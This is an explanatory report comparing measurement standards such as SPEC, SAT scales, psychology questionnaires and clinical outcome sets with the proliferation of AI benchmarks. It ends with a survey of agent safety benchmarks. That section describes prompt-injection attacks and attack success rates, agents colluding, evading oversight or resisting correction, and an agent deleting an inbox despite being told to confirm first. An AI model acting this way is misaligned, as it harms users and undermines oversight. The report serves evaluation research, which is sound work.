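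This keeps editions comparable, but it doesn't keep the average at a convenient number. Education Week (1995) reported average SAT scores of 428 in verbal and 482 in mathematics that year, though many people assumed that the average was 500, the midpoint of the 200-to-800 scale. A student who scored 450 on both sections was therefore above average in verbal and below average in mathematics. Education Week (1994) noted that such a student might divide study time equally when mathematics needed more work.

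The College Board therefore changed the SAT scale in April 1995. This "recentering" set the average score of a reference group at about 500 in both subjects. *The Recentering of SAT Scales and Its Effects on Score Distributions* (Dorans, 2002) describes the group as students who had taken the exam between October 1988 and June 1990, across 35 editions.

The College Board also published tables for converting individual and average scores. *SAT equivalent scores* (2011), on the blog *kitchen table math, the sequel*, lists a verbal score of 700 on the new scale as equivalent to 640 on the old one, and a mathematics score of 700 as equivalent to 710. An employer or college that compared two applicants' verbal scores without converting them could have mistaken the change of scale for a 60-point difference.

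Recentering kept students in the same order within each subject, except where rounding created or removed ties. But it could change their order on the combined score, because verbal and mathematics scores moved by different amounts. A student who was stronger on the verbal section could move ahead of one who was stronger in mathematics, even though neither had answered any more questions correctly.

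Education Week (1996) called the change contentious and reported the objection that an average of 500 obscured the earlier record of verbal scores. The conversion table partly addresses this objection, since anyone can use it to put the old averages on the new scale. But readers who see only the new average may not know to do this. Resetting the average to 500 every year would have been much worse, because the average could never show whether students were improving.

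The College Board had also revised the exam shortly before it changed the scale. When the 1995 averages rose by five points in verbal and three in mathematics, its officials attributed the gains to better-prepared students, not to the revision. Their main evidence was that students reported taking more honours-level courses. Their explanation is plausible, but these reports can't show whether the two versions of the exam were equally hard.

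### Psychological questionnaires

In psychology, measures multiply more than they wear out. *Psychological measures aren't toothbrushes* (Elson, Hussey and colleagues, 2023) takes its title from an old joke that no self-respecting psychologist wants to use anyone else's measure. In PsycInfo, an American Psychological Association database that records the tests used in each study, most measures appear only once or twice. But seven appear more than 10,000 times, including the PHQ-9, a depression questionnaire, and the Rosenberg self-esteem scale.

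Elson and colleagues tracked the spread of use with an index called normalised Shannon entropy. If *k* measures are in use and *p*₁ to *p*ₖ are their shares of all uses, the index is:

*E* = −(*p*₁ ln *p*₁ + … + *p*ₖ ln *p*ₖ) / ln *k*

If researchers use four questionnaires 25 times each, the fragmentation index is 100%. If they use one 97 times and the others once each, it is 12%. The index should fall towards zero as a field settles on standard measures, but Elson and colleagues found that psychology had remained about equally fragmented over the years. *A Fragmented Field* (Anvari, Alsalti and colleagues, 2025) used two databases covering some 30 years and found that fragmentation is increasing, with psychologists publishing thousands of new constructs (the traits or states they want to measure) and measures each year.

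The case against proliferation depends on whether researchers are duplicating measures or confusing them with one another, which a high index alone doesn't show. If the four questionnaires measured anxiety, memory, self-esteem and job satisfaction, using them equally often might be sensible.

#### One name for several things, several names for one thing

Psychologists use the term "jingle fallacy" for the mistake of assuming that measures with the same name measure the same thing. Elson and colleagues found 19 different tests called "theory of planned behavior questionnaire", 15 called "job satisfaction scale" and 11 called "self-efficacy scale". Suppose one job satisfaction scale mainly covers pay and another mainly covers colleagues. A pay rise might improve a company's score on the first but not the second, so two studies of it could appear to contradict each other.

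The jangle fallacy is the opposite mistake of assuming that measures with different names must measure different things. One research group might develop a "persistence scale" and another a "perseverance inventory" with almost the same questions. A reviewer who searched only for studies of persistence would miss the studies of perseverance, and each group might report as new something the other had already found.

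Even a single questionnaire can exist in several versions. Researchers drop questions that seem to work badly, reword others or calculate the total score differently, often without reporting it. Elson and colleagues note that studies that name the same questionnaire may therefore not be comparable. Many widely used measures also lack up-to-date norms (the typical scores in a population), so researchers can't tell whether their participants are unusual.

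#### A proposal for journals

Because no organisation controls these measures, Elson and colleagues want journals to act. Under their Standardisation Of BEhavior Research (SOBER) guidelines, researchers who introduce a measure would have to show, with data from a separate sample, that it adds something to existing ones, and those who modify a measure would have to justify the change. Journals would reject studies whose new measures lacked independent evidence of validity. Elson and colleagues also propose an open repository of questionnaires, scoring rules and norms to make existing measures easier to find. *Defragmenting psychology*, a companion article by Anvari and several of the same colleagues, calls for more effort to prevent further fragmentation.

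*Proliferation of measures contributes to advancing psychological science* accepts that guidelines could reduce trivial duplication, but argues that researchers need new measures to develop and test theories. If every study of depression used one questionnaire, for example, researchers could not easily discover that it missed an important symptom. The two positions are partly compatible, because the SOBER guidelines allow a new measure if its developers can show that it isn't redundant. The dispute is mainly about how much evidence to demand for a new idea before it has had time to prove useful.

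### Core outcome sets in clinical trials

Medical researchers often want to combine trials of a treatment, but they can't if one trial measured pain and another measured only swelling. *Why clinical trial outcomes fail to translate into benefits for patients* reports that all of the most-cited 2009 reviews from Cochrane, an organisation that summarises medical evidence, described problems with inconsistent outcomes. Rheumatologists had recognised the problem earlier. *Outcome measures in rheumatoid arthritis randomised trials over the last 50 years* (Kirkham, Boers and colleagues, 2013) recounts that American and European trials of rheumatoid arthritis had measured different things, and that some measures were redundant or insensitive to change.

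In 1992 a group of these researchers held the first Outcome Measures in Rheumatology (OMERACT) conference. Two years later the World Health Organization and an international rheumatology association approved a core outcome set, a minimum list of outcomes that every trial of a condition should measure and report. This set had seven outcomes, including pain, swollen joints and physical disability, plus X-rays in trials lasting at least a year. Researchers could still measure anything else. The later Core Outcome Measures in Effectiveness Trials (COMET) Initiative collects such sets for other conditions and promotes their use.

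#### Adoption in rheumatoid arthritis

Kirkham and colleagues checked 350 rheumatoid arthritis trials. The table shows how many trials shorter than a year measured all seven outcomes.

| Treatment | Published up to 1994 | Published later |
|---|---|---|
| Disease-modifying drugs | 9 of 33 (27%) | 17 of 20 (85%) |
| Symptom-modifying drugs | 2 of 50 (4%) | 5 of 17 (29%) |
| Biologic drugs | No trials | 26 of 28 (93%) |
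| Alternative therapies | 2 of 13 (15%) | 7 of 8 (88%) |
| Rehabilitation | 0 of 47 (0%) | 1 of 27 (4%) |

The change was slow. The COMET Initiative's *COS Uptake* reports that 60–70% of trials used the full set in 2009, fifteen years after the set was published, and just over 80% did from 2016 to 2018.

Regulators may have helped increase use of the core set. *Assessing the impact of a research funder's recommendation* notes that use rose after the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) endorsed the set in 1996 and the European Medicines Agency (EMA) in 1998. The COMET Initiative also cites a study that associated industry funding with greater use, which is consistent with regulators' influence because drug companies need their approval. But the timing doesn't distinguish the regulators' influence from the rheumatologists', because the organisations behind the core set also informed the regulators'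 guidance.

Awareness of the set mattered too. Among the drug researchers who answered Kirkham and colleagues' questions, 24 of the 25 who had used the full set knew about it when they designed their trials, while 9 of the 13 who hadn't used it did not know about it. But only half of the researchers contacted replied, and people who know a standard may remember it as more influential than it was.

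Researchers can agree on which outcomes to report without agreeing on how to measure them. Two trials can both report pain, one on a scale from 0 to 10 and the other with a detailed questionnaire. Kirkham and colleagues accepted a broad range of instruments, so the 85% in the table includes trials whose results readers still can't compare directly. Agreeing on a method can be hard. *Core outcome sets and trials of nutrition and metabolism interventions* describes one group that classed infection as an essential outcome but couldn't agree on how to measure it.

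#### Adoption elsewhere

Rheumatoid arthritis is unusual in how widely its trials use the core outcome set. Hughes, Clarke and Williamson (2021), in *A systematic review finds Core Outcome Set uptake varies widely*, looked for studies of the uptake of 337 core outcome sets and found studies for only 17. The share of trials that measured a full set ranged from 0% for gout to 82% for rheumatoid arthritis. For 8 of the 11 sets with such figures, at least one study found a share of 20% or less. One set had only a single outcome, yet just 3% of the relevant trials used it, so a short list doesn't ensure uptake.

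In *Use of core outcome sets was low in clinical trials*, Matvienko-Sikar, Avery and colleagues (2022) examined 95 trials from five leading medical journals. Two trials reported using part of a core outcome set, and none reported using a full one. These counts overstate the neglect of available sets, because they found a relevant set for only 31 of the other 93 trials. They matched these 31 trials with 39 sets, and in 9 of the 39 pairs the trial had measured every core outcome anyway. In a survey, 68% of the researchers who responded named a preference for choosing their own outcomes as a barrier to using the sets.

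Core outcome sets have also multiplied. *Core outcome sets in cancer clinical trials* counted 85 for cancer alone in COMET's database in June 2023. Many cover different kinds of cancer, so they needn't overlap. But Matvienko-Sikar and colleagues found more than one relevant set for nine of the trials they examined, so researchers who want to use a core outcome set may first have to choose one.

Regulators don't always recommend the same outcomes as core outcome sets. *Comparison of published core outcome sets with outcomes recommended in regulatory guidance* (Saldanha, Dodd and colleagues, 2022) found relevant FDA or EMA guidance for 38 of 98 recent sets. In the typical comparison, 70% of a set's outcomes had at least a general match in EMA guidance, and 52% did in FDA guidance. Exact matches were rarer, at 46% for the EMA and 26% for the FDA. None of the 38 sets referred to the corresponding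 guidance, although a company preparing a drug for approval would have to consider both.

### Owners, paying users and regulators

| Case | Who controls the measure? | Who can enforce its use? | Are results comparable? |
|---|---|---|---|
| SPEC | A consortium of competing manufacturers | SPEC decides which results it publishes | Within a suite, and across suites after rerunning the tests |
| SAT | The College Board | The College Board controls the exam | Across editions, and across the 1995 change after conversion |
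| Psychological questionnaires | Many separate authors | Journals could, but no general rule exists | Often not, even under the same name |
| Rheumatoid arthritis trials | Rheumatology organisations agreed on the outcomes | Drug regulators have influence | Most trials report the same outcomes, with varying instruments |
| Most other core outcome sets | Many separate groups | Some regulators and funders have influence | Usually only in part |

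SPEC's benchmarks and the SAT each had one organisation that could change the measure for everyone at once and announce when the change took effect, so users knew which results could be compared. Psychology had no such organisation, and a researcher who improved a questionnaire could easily add another version without removing the old one.

SPEC also has paying users. According to heise online's *Most important server CPU benchmark gets an update after 9 years*, the standard price of the 2026 suite is $3,000, though universities receive it free. The fees help SPEC maintain its tests. Rival manufacturers accept the same tests partly because they want to publish results that customers will trust, and SPEC can refuse or invalidate those results.

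No single body controlled which measures rheumatoid arthritis trials used, but regulators gave drug companies a reason to use the agreed set. Rehabilitation trials, which don't usually need a drug regulator's approval, hardly used it. Some other results don't fit this explanation. Adoption rose to 88% in trials of alternative therapies, where drug regulators should have had little influence, but reached only 29% in trials of symptom-modifying drugs, for which the rheumatologists had approved the set. There were only eight later trials of alternative therapies, so their high rate could be partly chance, but the low rate for symptom-modifying drugs still suggests that a regulator's support isn't enough.

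The seven most popular psychological tests are another exception, because they became common without a single organisation controlling psychological measurement. Nearly all widely used tests come from clinical psychology, and clinicians who assess patients repeatedly may have more reason to keep using the same test than researchers who run a single experiment. Shared practical needs can therefore produce a common measure without a central owner, although psychology's long list of unused questionnaires shows that this doesn't happen often.

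### How AI differs

AI systems change faster than most of the things these fields measure. Students' average ability shifts slowly enough for the College Board to use the same reference group for years, and patients with arthritis will still care about pain decades from now. Computers are the closest parallel. Dixit wrote in the early 1990s that processor performance was more than doubling every year. At that rate, it would have grown at least eightfold during the 1992 suite's useful life of about three years. METR's time horizon for AI agents doubles about every 3.6 months, so it grows eightfold in less than 11 months. The comparison is rough because processor speed and task length are different quantities, but it suggests that an AI benchmark might need replacing about three times as often.

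Slow agreement therefore does more harm in AI. If evaluators took fifteen years to adopt a common measure, as rheumatologists did, models would probably saturate it long before most evaluators used it. SPEC's practice of running two suites side by side for a few months suits AI's pace better because it doesn't require a test to last.

Common items and reruns are also harder to use in AI. Common items need more protection from contamination than they do in school exams, where a student who remembers a few questions can help only a few friends. Keeping an old test, as Henning did, doesn't help if the older model is no longer available.

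## Why do many new benchmarks appear instead of one successor?

Developers who wanted to replace SWE-Bench Pro in 2026 could choose among DeepSWE, ProgramBench, SWE-Marathon and FrontierCode, whereas computer makers in the same position would have waited for SPEC's next suite. AI researchers may have more things to measure. Conferences may also reward new tests more than repaired ones, developers may prefer to publish different scores, companies may profit from selling tests, and there may be no organisation responsible for continuing an old series. These explanations can all be true, but some have much better evidence than others.

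### New abilities and new risks

Some new tests are clearly necessary. For example, GLUE's language tasks don't measure whether an agent can fix software or will obey an instruction hidden in an email.

Even two established tests can be poor substitutes for each other. *The Growing Pains of Frontier Models* (2026) compares the scores of 34 models on the science test GPQA Diamond and the coding test SWE-bench Verified. The correlation is 0.72, and the best-fitting line is:

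GPQA score = 0.513 × SWE-bench score + 46.4

By this formula, a model that solves 60% of the coding tasks should score about 77% on the science questions. But the 95% prediction interval runs from 61% to 93%, so the coding score is weak evidence of how good the model is at science. Some of the scatter probably comes from faulty tasks and different scaffolds, so the underlying abilities may be more closely related than the scores are.

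The need for different measurements explains why coding and science have separate tests, but it explains less well why there are several new coding tests, each with its own rules. SWE-Marathon has longer tasks and FrontierCode has stricter grading, but one suite could include both and report their results separately. SPEC did this in 1992 with integer and floating-point arithmetic.

Low usage suggests that not every new test meets a widespread need. Ott and colleagues found that many benchmarks attracted few results. *Open Datasets in Learning Analytics* (2026) reports something similar for research on educational data, where 204 papers used 172 datasets a total of 286 times, an average of fewer than two uses per dataset. But a rarely used test isn't necessarily redundant. A test of medical advice in a language with few speakers may have only two users, who have no other way to check whether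 a chatbot gives safe advice in that language.

### What researchers are rewarded for

A researcher who creates a benchmark can publish a paper that others may cite for years, while someone who corrects 20 faulty tasks in another team's benchmark may get only a line in its change log.

NeurIPS, a leading machine-learning conference, opened a Datasets and Benchmarks track in 2021 for work that often didn't fit among papers about algorithms. NeurIPS's *Reflecting on the 2025 Review Process from the Datasets and Benchmarks Chairs* (2025) reports that the track received 987 submissions in 2023, 1,820 in 2024 and 1,995 in 2025. It accepted 25.3% of them in 2024, almost the same share as the main conference. In a later post, NeurIPS reported that 84% of the papers accepted in 2025 introduced new datasets for benchmarks or evaluation. If the acceptance rate stayed the same, this one conference accepted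 about 420 such papers that year.

These figures fit the idea that researchers build what they can publish, but they don't prove it. The track exists for datasets, so most of its papers will introduce one, and some would have appeared elsewhere without it. The timing is more suggestive. *Reduced, Reused and Recycled* (Koch, Denton and colleagues, 2021) observed that the field undervalued careful work on datasets compared with work on algorithms. NeurIPS then gave such work a prestigious outlet, and submissions grew quickly until 2025, when growth slowed to 10%.

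Reviewers usually have to judge a new benchmark before other researchers have used it. The track's chairs wrote that a dataset's merit can be highly subjective, since one for a small research area may be as valuable as one for a popular problem. In a survey of 155 reviewers, 11% said they had relied on the paper without inspecting the dataset directly. Researchers can therefore get a publication from a benchmark that turns out to be faulty or that nobody else ever uses.

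Faults seem to be common. In *Automated Benchmark Auditing for AI Agents and Large Language Models*, Wang, Bianchi and colleagues (2026) had an AI agent inspect 34,285 tasks from 168 benchmarks. The benchmarks came from papers accepted by the NeurIPS track in 2025 and from the release reports of five leading models. The agent found major faults in 25.7% of the tasks, ranging from 13.2% in mathematics to 42.2% in safety.

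These percentages are rough because the agent makes mistakes too. Wang and colleagues compared its findings with lists of known faults for three benchmarks. Only 41% to 58% of the findings clearly matched a known fault, although at least one of the lists was incomplete. The agent clearly identified only 63% to 83% of the known faults.

#### The new rules for 2026

For 2026, NeurIPS renamed the track Evaluations and Datasets and widened its scope. A paper's main contribution can now be to analyse, criticise or redesign an existing test, and new benchmarks are welcome "when scientifically justified". The call for papers also requires anyone submitting a new benchmark suite to include working code. The organisers announced their first decisions under these rules in September 2026, so it's too early to know whether researchers will build fewer new benchmarks.

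The change may have less effect than one might expect. Audits of existing datasets were already welcome in the track, so lack of permission can't have been the main obstacle. Papers that check earlier work remain a small part of the conference. The Machine Learning Reproducibility Challenge (2026), an annual event for such papers, became an official NeurIPS track in 2026 and accepted 16 papers, compared with about 460 in the dataset track in 2024.

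### A game with ten groups

Sensible decisions by each research group can leave every group worse off. In a simple game with illustrative numbers, ten groups each choose between building a new suite and working on a shared one. A new suite is worth 3 points to the group that builds it and nothing to the others. Work on the shared suite earns the group that does it 1 point for modest credit, and it also gives all ten groups 0.5 points each because they get a better test.

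A group therefore gets 3 points if it builds a new suite and 1.5 if it works on the shared one. Either way, it also gets 0.5 points for every other group that works on the shared suite.

| Other groups working on the shared suite | Total for a group that builds a new suite | Total for a group that works on the shared suite |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3 | 1.5 |
| 5 | 5.5 | 4 |
| 9 | 7.5 | 6 |

In every row, a group gets 1.5 points more by building a new suite than by working on the shared one. If all ten groups therefore build new suites, each gets 3 points, whereas each would have gotten 1 + 10 × 0.5 = 6 if all ten had worked on the shared suite.

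The same problem arises with other numbers. Let *a* be the value of a new suite to its builder, *b* the credit for work on the shared suite, *c* the benefit of that work to each group, and *N* the number of groups. Everyone builds a new suite, although everyone would be better off sharing, whenever:

*b* + *c* < *a* < *b* + *N* × *c*

In the example, the inequality is 1.5 < 3 < 6. More credit for shared work would solve the problem. If *b* rose from 1 to more than 2.5, each group would do better by working on the shared suite. Conferences may therefore help by publishing good repairs, and AI auditors may help by making faults easier to find.

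#### When separate suites are better

The game's most important assumption is that all ten groups need the same measurement. Suppose instead that five groups study coding agents, five study medical chatbots, and neither half can use the other's suite. If each half shares a suite, every group gets 1 + 5 × 0.5 = 3.5 points. This is still more than the 3 points a group gets by building its own, so the best outcome is two suites. If only two groups can use the same suite, sharing gives each of them 1 + 2 × 0.5 = 2 points, so they do better by building their own. With these numbers, sharing is better only when more than four groups need the same measurement.

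The game also leaves out any value a new suite has to groups other than its builder. A second coding test, for example, can show whether a model's high score on the first was a fluke. If each new suite were worth more than a third of a point to each of the other nine groups, ten new suites would be better for everyone than one shared suite.

Finally, the groups choose once and can't make agreements. SPEC's members could agree on common tests, and a manufacturer that used different ones would have lost results that customers trusted. Research groups rarely have a similar way to hold one another to an agreement.

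### Which scores developers report

Developers strongly influence which tests matter because they choose which scores to publish with a new model. *The Growing Pains of Frontier Models* notes that most scores for leading models come from their developers and independent checks follow weeks or months later. Agarwal and Jain found no common set of benchmarks across developers.

Suppose two developers run the same ten tests and each developer's model wins five. If each developer publishes only its wins, the two reports have no test in common, and each model appears excellent at everything its developer measured. Readers can't compare the models, even though both developers have the scores needed to do so.

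Developers have different strengths to advertise. In the comparison of science and coding scores, Google's models did 5.5 points better on science than predicted from their coding scores, while Anthropic's did 6.9 points worse. Google would benefit if customers gave more weight to science tests, and Anthropic would benefit if they gave more weight to coding tests. This doesn't show that either company chose its tests for that reason. The advantage can change with the next model, since Anthropic's later Claude Opus 4.7 scored 2.9 points above the prediction.

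A missing score is hard to interpret. Agarwal and Jain point out that the developer may not have run the test, may have run it without publishing the result, or may have considered it irrelevant. Leaving out a score is sometimes reasonable, for example when the test is saturated.

Selective reporting is a better explanation for why no single successor takes over than for why researchers build so many benchmarks. It may still encourage researchers to build new ones, because a new test could become well known if even one large company's model does well on it. A repaired old test is less useful to a company that wants to show something new.

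### The business of benchmarking

Some companies that make benchmarks also sell related products. Scale AI, which built SWE-Bench Pro, sells training data to AI developers. Labelbox does too, and its *Reflections on NeurIPS 2025* says that academic research directly influences how it designs its datasets and benchmarks.

A test can be almost the same product as a training task, since both need an assignment, an environment for the model to work in, and a way to grade the result. In training, the model practises the task repeatedly and learns from the grades. A company that publishes a test on which leading models fail is therefore also advertising training tasks that might help them improve. A test under the company's own name advertises them better than repairs to a competitor's test would.

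This motive is plausible, but there is little public evidence of how much money is involved or whether it leads companies to build unnecessary tests. Commercial interests can also favour a common standard. SPEC sells the same suite to a whole industry, and Artificial Analysis benefits when more people quote its index.

Commercial funding may also make better tests possible. Lambert (2026), in *Artificial Analysis v5 and the benchmarker's dilemma*, argues that researchers know much more about raising scores than about creating meaningful benchmarks for the best models. Creating such benchmarks takes a lot of expert time, and few university groups could afford as much of it as FrontierCode needed.

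A benchmark's funding can give competitors a reason to want another test. OpenAI paid for FrontierMath and can see many of its private problems. Even if OpenAI never trains on them, a rival could reasonably prefer a mathematics test that no competitor has seen.

### Nobody in charge of the series

OpenAI had no duty to name a replacement when it stopped recommending SWE-Bench Pro. Neither OpenAI, Scale AI, nor the university researchers who built the original SWE-bench could choose the next test for everyone.

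Active maintainers can keep a benchmark useful for longer. Wang and colleagues report that the maintainers of Terminal-Bench 2, which tests work in a computer terminal, proposed fixes to 22 of its 89 tasks. OpenAI instead abandoned SWE-bench Verified, a version it had created, because of faults in it. OpenAI could have repaired it again, but this would not have removed the tasks from the models' training data.

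A government could appoint someone to develop standard benchmarks, though it might struggle to keep up. The Markup's *Everyone Is Judging AI by These Tests* reported in 2024 that a US executive order had asked the National Institute of Standards and Technology to develop AI benchmarks, but researchers said the industry was moving much faster than any government agency. The industry group MLCommons was also working on standard tests. Without official tests, developers had treated several existing benchmarks as standards, even though some were years old.

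*Characterizing Datasets for LLM-based Requirements Engineering* (2025) reviews datasets about working out what a piece of software must do, and describes a similar problem in this smaller field. Teams typically release a dataset for one purpose, which makes it hard to combine with others. The review recommends that teams treat datasets as long-lived infrastructure and describe other possible uses when publishing them, so that fewer teams duplicate existing datasets.

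Even when a benchmark's maintainer keeps releasing new versions, other researchers can start their own. ARC-AGI has had three versions, and Epoch AI has extended and corrected FrontierMath, but other reasoning and mathematics tests have appeared alongside them. The lack of a maintainer helps explain why people don't agree on a successor, but researchers would have their own reasons to build several even if there were one.

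### Many tests but few users

Studies of earlier benchmarks found that researchers were relying on fewer of them. Koch and colleagues used data from Papers With Code, the website that Ott and colleagues later studied. They examined how 26,691 papers in 133 areas of machine learning used 2,063 datasets. For each area they calculated a Gini coefficient, a measure better known from studies of income inequality. If dataset *i* has *xᵢ* uses, there are *n* datasets and the average number of uses is *x̄*, the coefficient is:

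*G* = Σ|*xᵢ* − *xⱼ*| / (2*n*²*x̄*)

The sum counts every pair of datasets twice, once in each order. Koch and colleagues multiplied the result by *n*/(*n* − 1) to correct for small samples. The corrected coefficient is 0 if papers use all datasets equally and 1 if they all use the same one.

By 2020 the median coefficient was 0.60. An area with four datasets would have this value if they accounted for 60%, 25%, 10% and 5% of uses. Koch and colleagues estimated that the coefficient had risen by 0.113 since 2015, after allowing for the size and age of each area. The trend was weaker in language processing, where the choice of statistical model affected whether the coefficient rose or fell.

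Most research areas created more datasets than they borrowed from other areas, but most of their papers used the borrowed ones. Image-generation researchers, for example, often used ImageNet, which was designed for recognising objects. A handful of elite institutions produced the dominant datasets.

Later studies also found heavy use of a few datasets. In every field that *DataFinder* (2023) examined, more than half of the papers using a public dataset chose at least one of the field's five most popular. Nearly half of the robotics papers used KITTI. *LAND* (2026) studied ten years of research on neuromorphic computing, which imitates how nerve cells process signals, and found that the median paper cited only one dataset. Communications of the ACM notes that teams have released thousands of AI datasets, but few became widely used.

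Proliferation and concentration are compatible because researchers can create many new tests while most papers keep using the same few. Unused tests even raise the Gini coefficient, a measure of concentration. Koch and colleagues left out datasets that only their creators had used. If the area with four datasets gained four more that no paper used, its coefficient would rise from 0.60 to 0.83, even though every paper would still use the same test as before.

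Recognition from other researchers doesn't guarantee use either. *Open Datasets in Learning Analytics* found that two winners of a dataset prize appeared in six papers each, while another winner appeared in only one.

These studies may not describe today's AI agents well. Koch and colleagues' figures end in 2020, and their evidence was weakest in language processing, the area closest to current models. The other studies cover training data as well as tests. Developers now often report results on many benchmarks for each model, so use may be less concentrated than it was.

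### Why a popular test is hard to leave

Researchers can get a publication from a new benchmark even if nobody else uses it. A developer gains much less from a score on such a benchmark, because customers want to compare models. Koch and colleagues also note that researchers use well-known benchmarks to make their own work look legitimate.

Suppose an old test has scores for 50 models and a better new one has scores for three. A developer who switches to the new test gives up 47 comparisons. If all developers switched together, they would soon have a better test and plenty of comparisons, but the first to switch loses the most. Reporting scores on both tests during the change would help, as SPEC's overlapping suites did, but someone has to pay for the extra runs.

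The computer scientist Arvind Narayanan told The Markup that people find it hard to leave a widely used benchmark because they want to compare new models with previous ones. When Google announced that its Gemini model had scored 90.0% on MMLU, Meta's chief executive replied that Meta's own model had scored about 82 on the same test. HellaSwag, a 2019 test about the next step in everyday events, still appeared in announcements of major models in 2024. Its lead author, Rowan Zellers, said that AI had been far less capable when the team created the test.

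Even if developers agree on a test, their results may not be comparable. *Evaluation Cards* (2026) collected MMLU-Pro scores from eight organisations and found that 98% lacked the setup details needed to verify them. For six models, the scores clearly differed between organisations.

A popular test's main advantage is that developers can compare a new model with, say, 50 others, but this is of little use once the test saturates and the best models all have nearly the same score. Developers then need another test at about the same time, and researchers have already built many. If each developer picks the one that suits its own model or customers, they will spread across several tests. This may explain why a field can rely on one benchmark for years and then fragment quickly. Coding tests fragmented in roughly this way after SWE-bench Verified, though its faulty tasks and leaked solutions also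 gave developers reasons to leave.

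## What has this produced in safety testing of AI agents?

Unlike coding tests, safety tests for AI agents were fragmented from the start. Li, Fung and colleagues (2026), in *Taxonomy and Consistency Analysis of Safety Benchmarks for AI Agents*, found 40 of them and concluded that their developers had worked largely independently, considering different threats and scoring agents differently.

Researchers needed new tests because agents take actions, some of which can't be undone. A filter can block a chatbot's harmful sentence before anyone reads it, but an agent can't take back an email it has sent. The chance of a harmful mistake also grows over a long task. If an agent had an independent 1% chance of a harmful mistake at each action, its chance of making at least one in 100 actions would be 1 − 0.99^100, or about 63%.

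Li and colleagues cite a user who reported in February 2026 that an agent had started deleting an inbox, even though the user had told it to confirm before acting. They link such incidents to software that drops a safety instruction when it summarises a long conversation to save space. None of the 40 benchmarks tests for this.

### A census of agent safety benchmarks

Between January and March 2026, Li and colleagues searched for benchmarks. Two of the 40 benchmarks date from 2023, 11 from 2024, 21 from 2025 and 6 from the first months of 2026. The table shows how many are mainly about each of ten risks. The numbers add up to 49 because some benchmarks have more than one main subject.

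| Risk | What goes wrong | Benchmarks |
|---|---|---|
| Direct misuse | A user asks for something harmful and the agent does it | 4 |
| Prompt injection | The agent obeys instructions that a stranger has hidden in its data | 5 |
| Tool misuse | The agent carries out a reasonable plan badly, for example by emailing the wrong person | 5 |
| Goal misalignment | The agent breaks rules to reach its target | 4 |
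| Multi-agent risks | Agents collude or spread one another's errors | 9 |
| Memory | Corrupted or lost memories change what the agent does | 7 |
| Environment | The agent damages its surroundings, such as a household | 3 |
| Autonomy and control | The agent evades oversight or resists correction | 6 |
| Privacy | The agent exposes sensitive data | 6 |
| Robustness | The agent behaves inconsistently or acts on invented information | 0 |

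Part of the growth comes from new concerns. Of the 27 benchmarks that appeared in 2025 or 2026, six are mainly about autonomy and eight are mainly about multi-agent risks. Only one of the 13 earlier benchmarks was mainly about either risk, and it dealt with multi-agent risks.

Benchmarks on the new subjects also fragmented quickly. Three recent ones cover collusion between agents. ColludeBench measures how reliably auditors detect secret collusion, MultiAgentFraudBench measures how often agents' joint frauds succeed, and Colosseum measures how much the colluding agents gain. All three things are worth measuring, but no one can combine the results to find out which of two models is more likely to collude.

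The counts are approximate. One author assigned every benchmark to its risks, and three AI models then checked the entries for mistakes. The models suggested no change to 99.1% of the entries, but Li and colleagues warn that this figure probably overstates how reliable the entries are, because the models were given the existing answers.

### How the 40 benchmarks test safety

Li and colleagues also compared the benchmarks' methods along six lines, which they call axes. The table gives the most common choice on each.

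| Question about the method | Most common choice | Benchmarks |
|---|---|---|
| Where does the pressure to misbehave come from? | Hostile content in the agent's environment | 13 of 40 |
| How realistic is the environment? | A sandbox | 34 of 40 |
| What can the agent do? | Use a fixed set of tools | 26 of 40 |
| How do evaluators decide what was unsafe? | By fixed rules | 28 of 40 |
| What do they judge? | Single actions | 16 of 40 |
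| Do they also measure usefulness? | No | 24 of 40 |

A sandbox is an isolated environment, often with simulated tools, where evaluators can watch an agent misuse a bank account without risking real money. But the agent may behave differently in a company's real systems. Li and colleagues argue that more realistic tests reveal more unsafe behaviour. In OpenAgentSafety, agents with real tools behaved unsafely in 50% to 86% of the tasks where harm was possible, compared with 23.9% in ToolEmu, where a language model imitates the tools.

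This is weak evidence that realism has an effect, because the 23.9% is for the safest agent in ToolEmu and the two benchmarks use different tasks. A better experiment would test the same agents on the same tasks in both kinds of environment.

The 24 benchmarks that measure only safety can give high scores to agents that are of little use. Suppose a hospital tests two agents on 100 dangerous requests and 100 ordinary ones. The first agent refuses 95 of the dangerous requests and completes 90 of the ordinary ones. The second refuses all the dangerous requests but also 80 of the ordinary ones. A test with only dangerous requests would rank the second agent higher, even though it would be much less useful to the hospital.

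Twelve of the benchmarks use attack success rate, or a close variant, as their main measure. Their results are still hard to compare because the rate depends on the attack as well as the agent. On InjecAgent, attacks on GPT-4 succeeded in 24% of cases, and in 47% after the testers strengthened the wording. A model with a rate of 30% on one benchmark may therefore be safer than a model with 20% on another, if the first model faced stronger attacks.

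Seven benchmarks touch on robustness, but none is mainly about it. For example, an agent might ask for confirmation when a user writes "pay this invoice" but not when the user writes "settle this bill". It would get a perfect score on a test that used only the first wording. Evaluators need to repeat and reword tests to tell a dependable agent from one that happened to get a favourable wording.

### Three meanings of "unsafe"

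AgentHarm, AgentDojo and ODCV-Bench are among the 40. All three report unsafe behaviour as a percentage, but they differ in who wants the harm to happen.

#### AgentHarm

*AgentHarm* (Andriushchenko, Souly and colleagues, 2024) tests how agents respond when the user asks for something harmful. It has 110 openly malicious tasks in 11 categories, such as fraud and harassment, expanded to 440 by varying the instructions. Agents work with simulated tools and usually need several to finish a task. Each harmful task is paired with a harmless one. For example, ordering a forged passport is paired with reporting a lost one to a consulate.

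The main result is a harm score that gives partial credit. If a task has four equally weighted checks and the agent passes two, it gets 50%. An average of 50% could mean that an agent finished half of the tasks and refused the rest, or got halfway through all of them. Specialists can misread such a score. For example, Li and colleagues describe GPT-4o's harm score of 48.4% in 2024 as the share of harmful tasks it completed.

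They also list AgentHarm among the 24 benchmarks that measure only safety. But Andriushchenko and colleagues ran agents on the harmless tasks too, and used the results to check whether an agent had the skill to do the harmful ones. Moving AgentHarm out of that group would leave 23, still more than half.

#### AgentDojo

*AgentDojo* (Debenedetti, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) tests agents in situations where the user's request is harmless but a third party is hostile. It has 97 ordinary tasks, such as paying a bill, set in simulated workplaces, messaging services, banks and travel agencies. Combining these tasks with attackers' goals produces 629 security cases, in which the agent comes across text from the attacker while working for the user. A program then checks the state of the simulated accounts, so no AI judge is needed.

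The targeted attack success rate is the share of cases in which the attacker achieves their goal. Debenedetti and colleagues found that more capable models tended to be easier to attack, partly because weaker ones often failed to carry out the attacker's instructions.

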